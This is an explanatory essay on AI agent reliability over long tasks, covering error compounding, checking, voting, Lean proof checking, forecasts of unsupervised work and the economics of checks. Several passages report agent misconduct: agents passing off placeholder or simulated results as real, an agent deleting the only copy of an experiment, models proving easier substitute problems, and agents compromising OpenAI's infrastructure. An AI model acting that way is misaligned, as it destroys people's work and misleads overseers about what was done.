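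Declining to answer does carry over to agents, because an unsure agent can stop and ask. Present incentives discourage this. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, is one of the benchmarks that give no credit for declining, and Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence targets to it. The format of a request can also discourage declining. In tests for OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), researchers removed the images from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer 54% of the time when it could reply freely and 89% of the time under strict rules, such as replying only with a whole number. Software that passes results from one step to the next often imposes such rules.

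Some tests of agents already count a task as failed if the answer contains a false claim. In a benchmark of 120 legal jobs, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

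## How checking and redundancy change the arithmetic

The p^n formula assumes that every error is fatal. Suppose instead that an agent errs on a fraction e of its steps, and that the agent or an outside checker repairs a fraction r of those errors. The fatal error rate is then e(1 − r), and the agent completes n steps with probability (1 − e(1 − r))^n. The table uses an error rate of 1%.

| Errors repaired | Fatal error rate | 50% horizon |
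|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | about 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.5% | about 140 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | about 690 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | about 6,900 steps |

Repairing 90% of errors lengthens the horizon as much as making 90% fewer errors. The two improvements multiply, so if a new model makes half as many errors as the old one and leaves half as large a share of them unrepaired, its horizon is four times as long.

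Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent wrongly "corrects" one in 1,000 of its good steps and those new errors stay in the work, the 690-step horizon falls to about 350. Even if the agent repaired every original error, the new ones would limit the horizon to about 700 steps.

### What an unlimited horizon requires

As long as r stays fixed below 100%, the horizon is finite. It has no limit only if the fatal error rates of all future steps add up to a finite total. If the rate were 1%/i at step i, the total would grow without limit and the agent would eventually fail. If it were 1%/i², the total would never exceed 1.7%, and the agent would have a 98% chance of never failing.

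Errors don't become rarer by themselves as tasks get longer, but a developer can add more checks. If one check misses 10% of errors and different checks miss errors independently, two checks miss 1% and three miss 0.1%, so each additional check makes the horizon ten times longer. This works only if the checks are independent, the errors can still be repaired when a check finds them, and the repairs are sound.

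Checks also have to come often enough. Suppose a perfect checker examines the work in blocks, and the agent has to redo any block that contains an error. At 99% per-step reliability, blocks of ten steps add 11% to the total work, while blocks of 100 steps multiply it by 2.7 and blocks of 1,000 steps by about 23,000. A perfect test at the end of a long task is therefore of little practical use.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, model an agent's run as a Markov chain. The agent moves between states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, until the run ends in success or fatal failure. In the simplest version there is one working state. At each step the agent succeeds with probability μ, fails fatally with probability ε, and otherwise keeps working. Its chance of eventual success is

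μ / (μ + ε)

Harmless failures don't appear in this formula because they only delay the agent. Suppose a job has many stages, and each attempt at a stage has a 50% chance of being right, a 49.9% chance of being harmlessly wrong and a 0.1% chance of being fatally wrong. The agent has a 99.8% chance of getting through each stage, needs about two attempts per stage on average, and has a 50% horizon of about 350 stages. Counting every failed attempt as fatal would give a predicted horizon of one stage.

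Tran-Truong and Le fitted larger chains to simulated runs of seven agent designs. The fitted chains predicted the share of other simulated runs that would succeed by a given step, with errors of at most about five percentage points. They left tests on raw runs from real benchmarks for later work. Real agents may also break the assumption that only the current state matters, for instance through self-conditioning. The method's test for such memory detected it in all 15 simulated data sets where the next state also depended on the previous one.

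### What happens after a first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured recovery in 2,518 real runs. The agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. A step was one round of reasoning, action and result. Runs averaged 28 steps in software, 33 in the terminal and ten in biology. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, meaning the first decision that was wrong on the evidence available and led away from a solution.

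Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs with such a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When there was no error message or other visible sign of trouble, agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven. About 84% of failed runs on software and terminal tasks ended on a step that looked correct.

Recovery varied greatly by kind of work. The horizons in the table are rough calculations that treat the error rate after a correct step as e and the recovery rate as r.

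| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Error rate after a wrong step | 40% | 58% |
| Runs that recovered from the first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| 50% horizon without recovery | 23 steps | 13 steps |
| 50% horizon with recovery | 82 steps | 16 steps |

Recovery lengthens the horizon on software tasks more than threefold but barely changes it on terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software, a failing test reveals a mistake the agent missed, and a passing test confirms the fix.

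The jump in error rate after a wrong step isn't proof of self-conditioning, because a step that continues a bad plan also counts as wrong.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that agents fail long tasks because they rarely catch and reverse an early mistake, rather than because they make more mistakes. Their data better support the claim about reversing mistakes than the claim about catching them. In software tasks, agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In terminal tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. The agents that noticed may have done so too late, or not known what to do about it. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, so an uncorrected early mistake doesn't explain them.

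Finding the first mistake in a failed run is difficult even for another model. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models of early 2026 the full record of each failed run. The best identified the exact step where the first mistake occurred in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs.

The researchers then trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, to label each step as correct or incorrect. Scout also improved success rates when it chose the most promising of several finished runs:

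| Benchmark | Single run | Best run chosen by Scout | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

The large gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to about seven of its 89 tasks, and most of Scout's training examples came from terminal work. Scout scored whole runs in these tests. Rahman and colleagues propose using it to stop an agent just after a mistake so it can back up, but they didn't test this. Their results therefore show the value of choosing between runs, but not of repairing a run in progress.

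### Voting on a million small steps

Choosing between complete runs helps only if at least one succeeds. On a task with a million steps, even an agent that is 99.99% reliable at each step would almost never produce a successful run. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, therefore applied redundancy to every step.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models working alone usually fail with more than five or six disks.

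Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh copy of a model for each move. Each copy received the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but not the long history of earlier moves. It returned one move and the new position, which the software passed to the next copy.

For each move, the software collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. Suppose only two answers are possible and each vote is right with probability p. If the right answer wins, it has some number j + k of votes against j for the wrong one, and that sequence of votes has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The first is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, so

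P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When votes are 99% right, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99^k to 1.

| Required lead k | Errors per step | Success over a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

A lead of three leaves about one error in a million steps, which is still too many for a million-step task. Raising the lead to four reduces the expected number of errors to about 0.01. For a billion steps, a lead of five would give a 90% chance of success with a quarter more votes per step. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of votes grows as s × ln s.

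The cost stays this low only if the pieces are small. When each vote covers many steps, most answers contain an error, so the right answer rarely accumulates votes. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in a piece, as it does when checks are widely spaced.

They ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It made roughly one error per 1,000 answers of ordinary length. At that rate, the system would succeed over a million steps about 37% of the time with a lead of two and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. They chose three, and the system got every move right.

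This result shows that a model with modest per-step reliability can complete a very long task, but the task suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, all the steps were similar, and the software could compare answers exactly. A conventional program can also solve the puzzle. In a smaller experiment, models split multiplication problems into pieces themselves and voted on both the splits and the answers. They solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and reached 95% accuracy with two six-digit numbers. Most work is harder to divide, and two good answers to an open-ended question rarely match word for word.

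### When votes share an error

Voting fails if the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, and requiring a larger lead then makes the error more likely. Suppose that on some step the right answer gets 40% of votes and a single wrong answer gets the rest. One vote is right 40% of the time, but requiring a lead of four votes selects the right answer only 16% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten does so less than 2% of the time.

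A few such steps are enough to ruin a long task. If a million-step task contained ten of them, the average accuracy of single votes would fall by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but the chance of completing the task with a lead of four would fall from 99% to about one in 70 million. Average per-step reliability therefore isn't enough to predict how well voting will work.

Meyerson and colleagues found signs that separate runs of the model tend to fail on the same steps. In a trial, they ran the model twice on 10,000 steps, and it never failed both times on the same step. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two, at most, that independent errors would have produced. This happened when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers reduced the number of double errors, because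 the reasoning behind them had often gone wrong.

Step 10,241 still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The right answer eventually won, but nothing obvious distinguished this step from the others beforehand. The researchers suggest rewording the question for each vote or using different models, so that votes are less likely to share a mistake. But different models can still have the same gap in their training data or misread the same ambiguous instruction.

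### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker avoids the problem of shared errors among voters, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many agents agree on it. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far checking can extend an agent's work. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean's checker accepted all 175,187 files. Checking the proof takes far less work than finding it, and a separately written checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

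Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a second case, in which dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with only occasional high-level direction from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If the agents had worked without a checker and proved each theorem correctly 99.99% of the time, they would have had a 5% chance of getting all of them right. But the proof checker, Lean, rejects faulty proofs, so the agents could try again when one failed.

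The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 for every line of the finished proof. A line contains far fewer tokens than that, so most of them went on reasoning, failed attempts and coordination.

Lean also couldn't keep the agents coordinated. In early attempts, they lost track of the project's overall state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which and helps agents choose what to prove next. Even so, about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts. A theorem that Lean has accepted remains usable even if the run that produced it fails, so later agents can start from it.

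A checker this dependable still needs outside support. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed four things about that proof:

- The formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- It proves that exact statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The last condition guards against faults in Lean itself. Its official checker once had a soundness bug, which developers fixed within four hours of finding it, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Using several checkers is another form of redundancy, and it helps because different people wrote them in different programming languages.

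The first and third conditions guard against a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead. For both famous theorems, experts could compare the result with a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A company that wants to prove its payroll software correct has no such statement, so someone first has to define "correct" for every kind of employee and contract. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that machines may never fully take over this task, because it depends on knowing what people want.

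### Work without a cheap checker

Most jobs are harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than work that no program can assess. Software tests take little effort to run and catch many errors, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. The outcome of a business plan or a legal argument may take months to appear, and even then the cause of a failure may be unclear.

Another model can act as the checker, but the models that Rahman and colleagues tested made too many mistakes. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of failed software runs, but it also flagged about 55% of successful ones, by calculation from its published scores. If an agent succeeded in 75% of runs and a user accepted only those that GPT-5.5 approved, the failure rate among accepted runs would fall from 25% to about 12%, but the user would discard 62% of all runs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed about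 two thirds of the failures. Newer models may be better judges, but they would have to be far better to come close to a proof checker.

Repeated checks by the same model help less than independent checks would, because the model may overlook the same error every time. If a checker misses 18% of failures at random, three checks together miss 0.6%, but if it misses them because it doesn't understand a particular kind of fault, all three miss the same 18%.

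When no automatic check exists, agents may also hide their failures. Rahman and colleagues found that some agents filled gaps with placeholder results or reported a simulated run as a real one, most often in open-ended scientific tasks. A checker that reads only the final report would count these failures as successes.

Some errors can no longer be repaired when the work is checked. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. The audit found 65 unsafe actions like this one, about three quarters of them irreversible. Even a perfect test of the finished work would not have saved the experiment. Deletions, payments and messages to customers have to be checked before they happen, by a person if no program can do it reliably.

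## Forecasting when agents can work unsupervised

To forecast when an agent can do a job unsupervised, a manager needs to know how long the job takes a person, what success rate it requires and how fast horizons are growing. Suppose the 50% horizon is R times as long as the 99% horizon, and both double every D months. The 99% horizon then reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon by

delay = D × log2(R)

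because log2(R) is the number of doublings between the two. If R were 8, the delay would be three doublings.

R is about 69 with a constant hazard rate and about 312 with a logistic curve that has a slope of 0.8. The table applies the formula to these and other ratios, using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and the slower long-run figure of seven months.

| Success rate and curve | Ratio to 50% horizon | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
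|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, constant hazard | 3.1 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 80%, logistic | 5.7 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 99%, constant hazard | 69 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99%, logistic | 312 | 30 months | 58 months |
| 99.9%, constant hazard | 693 | 34 months | 66 months |
| 99.9%, logistic | 5,600 | 45 months | 87 months |

In November 2026 the leading models had a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will complete 99% of such week-long tasks in September 2028 assuming a constant hazard rate, or in May 2029 assuming the logistic curve. If horizons double every seven months, the dates are June 2030 and September 2031, so the same measurement gives dates up to three years apart.

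Most jobs are shorter than a week. For a job that takes a person L hours, when the current 50% horizon is h hours, the wait for 99% success is D × log2(R × L/h). With a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the wait for a one-hour job is three months with a constant hazard rate and 11 months with the logistic curve. A negative result means the agent has already reached 99%, which in this example is true for jobs of up to 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate and up to eight minutes with the logistic curve.

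### If the ratio or the doubling time changes

If R changes, the 99% horizon no longer doubles every D months. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months and R starts at 312 but halves each year, the 99% horizon doubles every 2.8 months, and the delay shrinks from 30 months to 23. If R doubles each year instead, the 99% horizon doubles every 5.1 months, and the delay grows to 43 months. If R doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would never grow, even though the 50% horizon would keep growing.

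R could shrink if developers focus on removing occasional failures from easy work, or grow if they focus on harder problems. Extending the fitted curves behind METR's headline estimates to 99% success gives an R of about 90 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 2,300 for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. This apparent growth may come from the curve fitting, so it is weak evidence for a longer delay.

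The doubling time may change too. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the delay is 17 months for a ratio of 69 and 21 months for a ratio of 312. If each takes 10% longer, the delays are 28 and 43 months. In the faster case, the horizon would grow without limit within 36 months, which is possible only if agents become able to recover from nearly all their errors.

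### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

These dates apply to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks without human intervention when the tasks would take a person two to four hours.

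| Human time | Unassisted success in March 2026 | Unassisted success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Two points are just enough to fit a logistic curve. If each group of tasks is placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon was about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grew from about four to about eight. The 80% figures are very rough. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, not 16.

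Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An average horizon could therefore be far too pessimistic for one job and far too optimistic for another.

OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate with help was more than twice the rate without it. Agents might have succeeded without some of these interventions, since a researcher may step in to save time or because the goal has changed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out uncertain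 cases, which could bias the rates in either direction.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But its agents still failed or needed help with most tasks of a few hours. Both statements can be true, because the first describes task capability and the second describes reliability across all the tasks researchers delegate.

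Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole, and concluded that AI was automating some components while people remained involved. An October 2026 article in the online publication Decrypt, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure isn't a failure rate, because a developer might steer an agent through a change it could have made alone, and because it counts small changes as well as large ones.

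Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so this figure doesn't measure unsupervised work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He expects people to hand over whatever they can specify as a task and keep the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still necessary.

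More delegation doesn't necessarily produce more research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, reads OpenAI's charts as showing that researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Unreliable agents could explain this, but so could a shortage of computing power, and OpenAI's September report names compute as a limit on research.

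### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam challenges forecasts based on METR's trend. He compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal 80% horizons with the METR time horizons that benchmarks would predict. The predicted horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

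For the same models, the predicted 80% horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models as of 1 September 2026, the conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

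The ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison because it doesn't measure task length, so any error in converting it to hours distorts the ratio. But Naam also compared the companies' horizons with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that doesn't depend on this conversion, and found ratios of 111 and 114. METR's tests also point to a large gap. If the 50% horizon is five to ten times the 80% horizon, as in METR's recent estimates, a 50% horizon of about 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of four to eight hours, which is 20 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

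Some delegated tasks may be impossible, for example because the researcher asks for a fix to a fault that doesn't exist or forgets to give the agent access to a file. Even a small share of such tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon. If 15% are impossible, the agent needs a 94% success rate on the others to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, that makes the 80% horizon 5.7 times shorter. A share of 19% would make it about 42 times shorter, more than enough to account for the 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI. At 20% or more, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

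Impossible tasks have much less effect on the horizon at 50% success. If they made up 19% of all tasks, they would shorten it by a factor of only 1.8. METR's 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures, and impossible tasks alone would explain that gap only if they made up about half of what OpenAI's researchers delegated. Impossible tasks may therefore explain much of the gap at 80% success but not the gap at 50%. Having people attempt a sample of the same tasks would show how many can be done.

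Changes in what people delegate make the trend harder to interpret. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the higher success rates could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Changes in delegation can also hide progress. OpenAI's September report says researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. If tasks of a given length also became harder, a better agent could have the same success rate as its predecessor. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human corrects for length but not for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

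Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's comparison. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Naam replies that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that METR had to redact the most compelling evidence from its report. A lead at Anthropic also couldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much better on METR's tasks than on OpenAI's own tasks.

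Naam attributes the gap mainly to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. This agrees with METR's finding that models do much worse on work that depends on judgment. The evidence supports a large gap between benchmarks and delegated research, but not a precise ratio between the 80% horizons, because a few percentage points of impossible tasks can change that ratio severalfold. It also gives only limited support to the claim that growth is much slower. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's suite.

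The forecast still depends heavily on the starting data. If OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours keeps doubling every five months and the hazard rate is constant, its agents will complete 99% of week-long research tasks in early 2031, whereas METR's figures gave September 2028. If more than 1% of the delegated tasks remain impossible, agents will never reach 99%.

### What timeline models count as success

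Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, often called timeline models, mostly use lower success thresholds than a cautious employer would. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, extrapolates METR's 80% horizon. The original scenario suggested that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability.

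The group's models estimate when AI could replace the programmers at an AI company. They extrapolate the 80% horizon until it reaches a length the forecasters consider sufficient, and they allow each doubling to take less time than the one before. The forecasters choose both the required length and the amount of acceleration largely by judgment, since nobody has observed an AI system that can replace a whole programming staff.

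Requiring a long horizon can partly make up for a low success threshold. An agent that completes 80% of tasks lasting a working year of 2,000 hours also completes 99% of 90-hour tasks if its hazard rate is constant, or 99% of 36-hour tasks if its success rate follows the logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. Requiring 99% on the year-long tasks themselves would delay the forecast date by another 16 to 21 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Whether 80% is enough depends on what happens when the agent fails. A software company can test a program and discard it if it fails, so 80% may be enough to automate most of its coding, but the date forecast for that threshold is little help in predicting when a bank could let an agent send payments.

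Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model in February 2026. It drops the time horizon and assumes that the share of AI research and development that AI can automate follows an S-curve as effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows. The model's median forecast for automating more than 99% of this work was 2032. The 99% measures how much of the work is automated, so reliability enters only indirectly, since a laboratory would presumably not hand over tasks that agents often failed. If Narayanan is right about the work between tasks, the last 1% could keep people involved for longer than its size suggests.

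OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but expects it to work under human supervision. A forecast that AI will do most of a job can therefore come true well before anyone lets the AI work unsupervised.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving cars until 2022, has argued that the last failures take longest to remove. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called this a "march of nines", in which each nine takes about the same amount of work. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. There were impressive demonstrations of self-driving cars many years before companies could offer rides without a driver. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

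A constant amount of work per nine produces exponential growth, as in METR's trend, though it sounds more pessimistic. Going from 90% to 99% on tasks of a fixed length requires the horizon to grow about tenfold with a constant hazard rate, and twentyfold on the logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. At seven months per doubling, that takes 24 to 30 months, close to Tesla's 20 to 30 months per nine. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes 12 to 16 months. Karpathy's account and METR's trend therefore both imply exponential growth and differ, if at all, only in its speed. They would conflict if agents' ratio of horizons kept growing, because each nine would then take longer than the last.

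In the interview, Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because early systems lacked basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply. Karpathy doubted how much of this agents get from language models, which still have many gaps in their understanding. Another difference is that a programmer can discard faulty code, whereas a collision can't be undone. Karpathy accepted that failures in many jobs do less harm than failures in driving, but argued that those in serious software engineering can do as much, because one mistake can expose the private data of millions of people.

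The analogy with self-driving cars works best for tasks whose failures are serious and immediate. It also shows that a service can be more reliable than the agent it uses. Karpathy pointed out that self-driving companies employ remote staff to help their cars through difficult situations. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time and asks for help early enough to prevent nine tenths of its failures, only one job in 1,000 goes wrong. A company with people on call could therefore offer such a service while the agent alone was still about one nine short of the required reliability.

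### Deciding whether to check

A fixed target like 99% is too strict for some jobs and too lenient for others. The manager's choice depends on the following quantities:

- p is the agent's success rate on this kind of job.
- V is the value of a success.
- L is the average loss when a failure takes effect.
- K is the cost of checking one result.
- d is the share of failures that the check catches in time.
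- a is the cost of the run.

Without a check, the job is worth pV − (1 − p)L − a on average. With a check, it is worth pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − K − a, if a failure that the check catches costs nothing more. Skipping the check is the better choice when

1 − p < K / (d × L)

which means that the failure rate is so low that checking costs more than the losses it prevents. The job must also be worth more than nothing, or the manager should not give it to the agent at all.

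L depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If a share u of failures can be undone, L is u times the cost of undoing one, plus (1 − u) times the damage from a permanent one. The value of u may be close to 1 for a document with a saved copy, and is 0 for a message that a customer has already read.

In two example jobs, a success is worth $60, a run costs $3, and a check costs $10 and catches 90% of failures. In the first job, the agent sorts and labels product photographs, and the office keeps the originals. A failure costs $15 to notice and undo. In the second, the agent pays a supplier's invoice of $20,000. If the money goes to the wrong account, the company recovers it 60% of the time, at a cost of $500, and otherwise loses all of it. The average loss from a failure is 0.6 × $500 + 0.4 × $20,000, or $8,300.

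| Success rate | Photographs, unchecked | Photographs, checked | Payment, unchecked | Payment, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | $16 | −$4,123 | −$398 |
| 98% | $56 | $46 | −$110 | $29 |
| 99.9% | $57 | $47 | $49 | $46 |

For the photographs, the manager should skip the check whenever the agent's success rate is above 26%, because checking a result costs almost as much as undoing a failure. For payments, the agent isn't worth using below a success rate of 95%. Between 95% and 99.87%, it is worth using with a check, and above 99.87% the manager should skip the check.

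Suppose processing the invoice takes a person an hour and METR's horizons apply to it. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach the 99.87% threshold in 13 months with a constant hazard rate and 24 months with the logistic curve. They have already reached the threshold for the photographs. OpenAI's internal results fall far below METR's, so a manager should test the agent on real invoices before relying on either estimate.

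The rule works only if the average loss fairly summarizes what can go wrong. A rare disaster may be missing from a company's records and still make up most of L. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A few hundred uneventful runs would not have revealed a loss of that size. An owner who could not survive the worst case should also require a higher success rate than the average loss implies.

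Mistakes that look easy to undo can still waste other people's time. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A company can withdraw a manuscript in minutes, but L should include the hours readers may already have spent on it.

It is often best to check only the step that can't be undone. In an example from Anthropic that The Rundown AI describes, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had to review a tested change instead of watching the whole job. In the invoice example, the agent could match the invoice to the order, prepare the payment and ask for approval only before sending the money. If that lowered the cost of a check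 from $10 to $2 without making it less effective, the success rate needed to justify skipping it would rise from 99.87% to 99.97%. Cheaper checks therefore make agents useful sooner but give employers less reason to remove the human reviewer.

### Who can afford to retry

An agent needs to succeed only occasionally if its user can easily retry and recognise success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 45 attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one success. A company that gives an agent 1,000 jobs and wants a 90% chance that none goes wrong needs a success rate of 99.99% on each job.

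This asymmetry matters for misuse because an attacker trying to break into a computer network may need only one success, while a company that uses the same model to run its network can be harmed by one failure. The attacker may not need retries. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off, no active defenders and some extra access at the start.

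The delay formula can also estimate how much earlier agents meet the attacker's needs. With a constant hazard rate, an agent's 5% horizon is 4.3 times its 50% horizon and about 300 times its 99% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents reach 5% success on tasks of a given length 30 months before they reach 99%. On the logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, the gap is 49 months. For tasks of similar length and difficulty, harmful uses where failure is acceptable could therefore become practical years before dependable unsupervised work.

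The calculation exaggerates what retries can achieve if runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, as METR's do, because another attempt doesn't help with a task that the agent always fails. The best model also depends on whether the user can retry. Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same average score on office and customer-service tasks, but someone who could retry freely would get more from Kimi-K3, which solved more of the tasks at least once. A company that doesn't check the agent's work would be safer with GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every run on more of the tasks.

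Defenders can also make retries risky. Suppose an attacker's agent succeeds on 5% of attempts, and each failed attempt has some chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If that chance is 10%, the attacker eventually succeeds 34% of the time. If it is 50%, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time. Good detection makes the attacker's position more like that of the company with the invoice, for whom one failure can cost more than many successes are worth.
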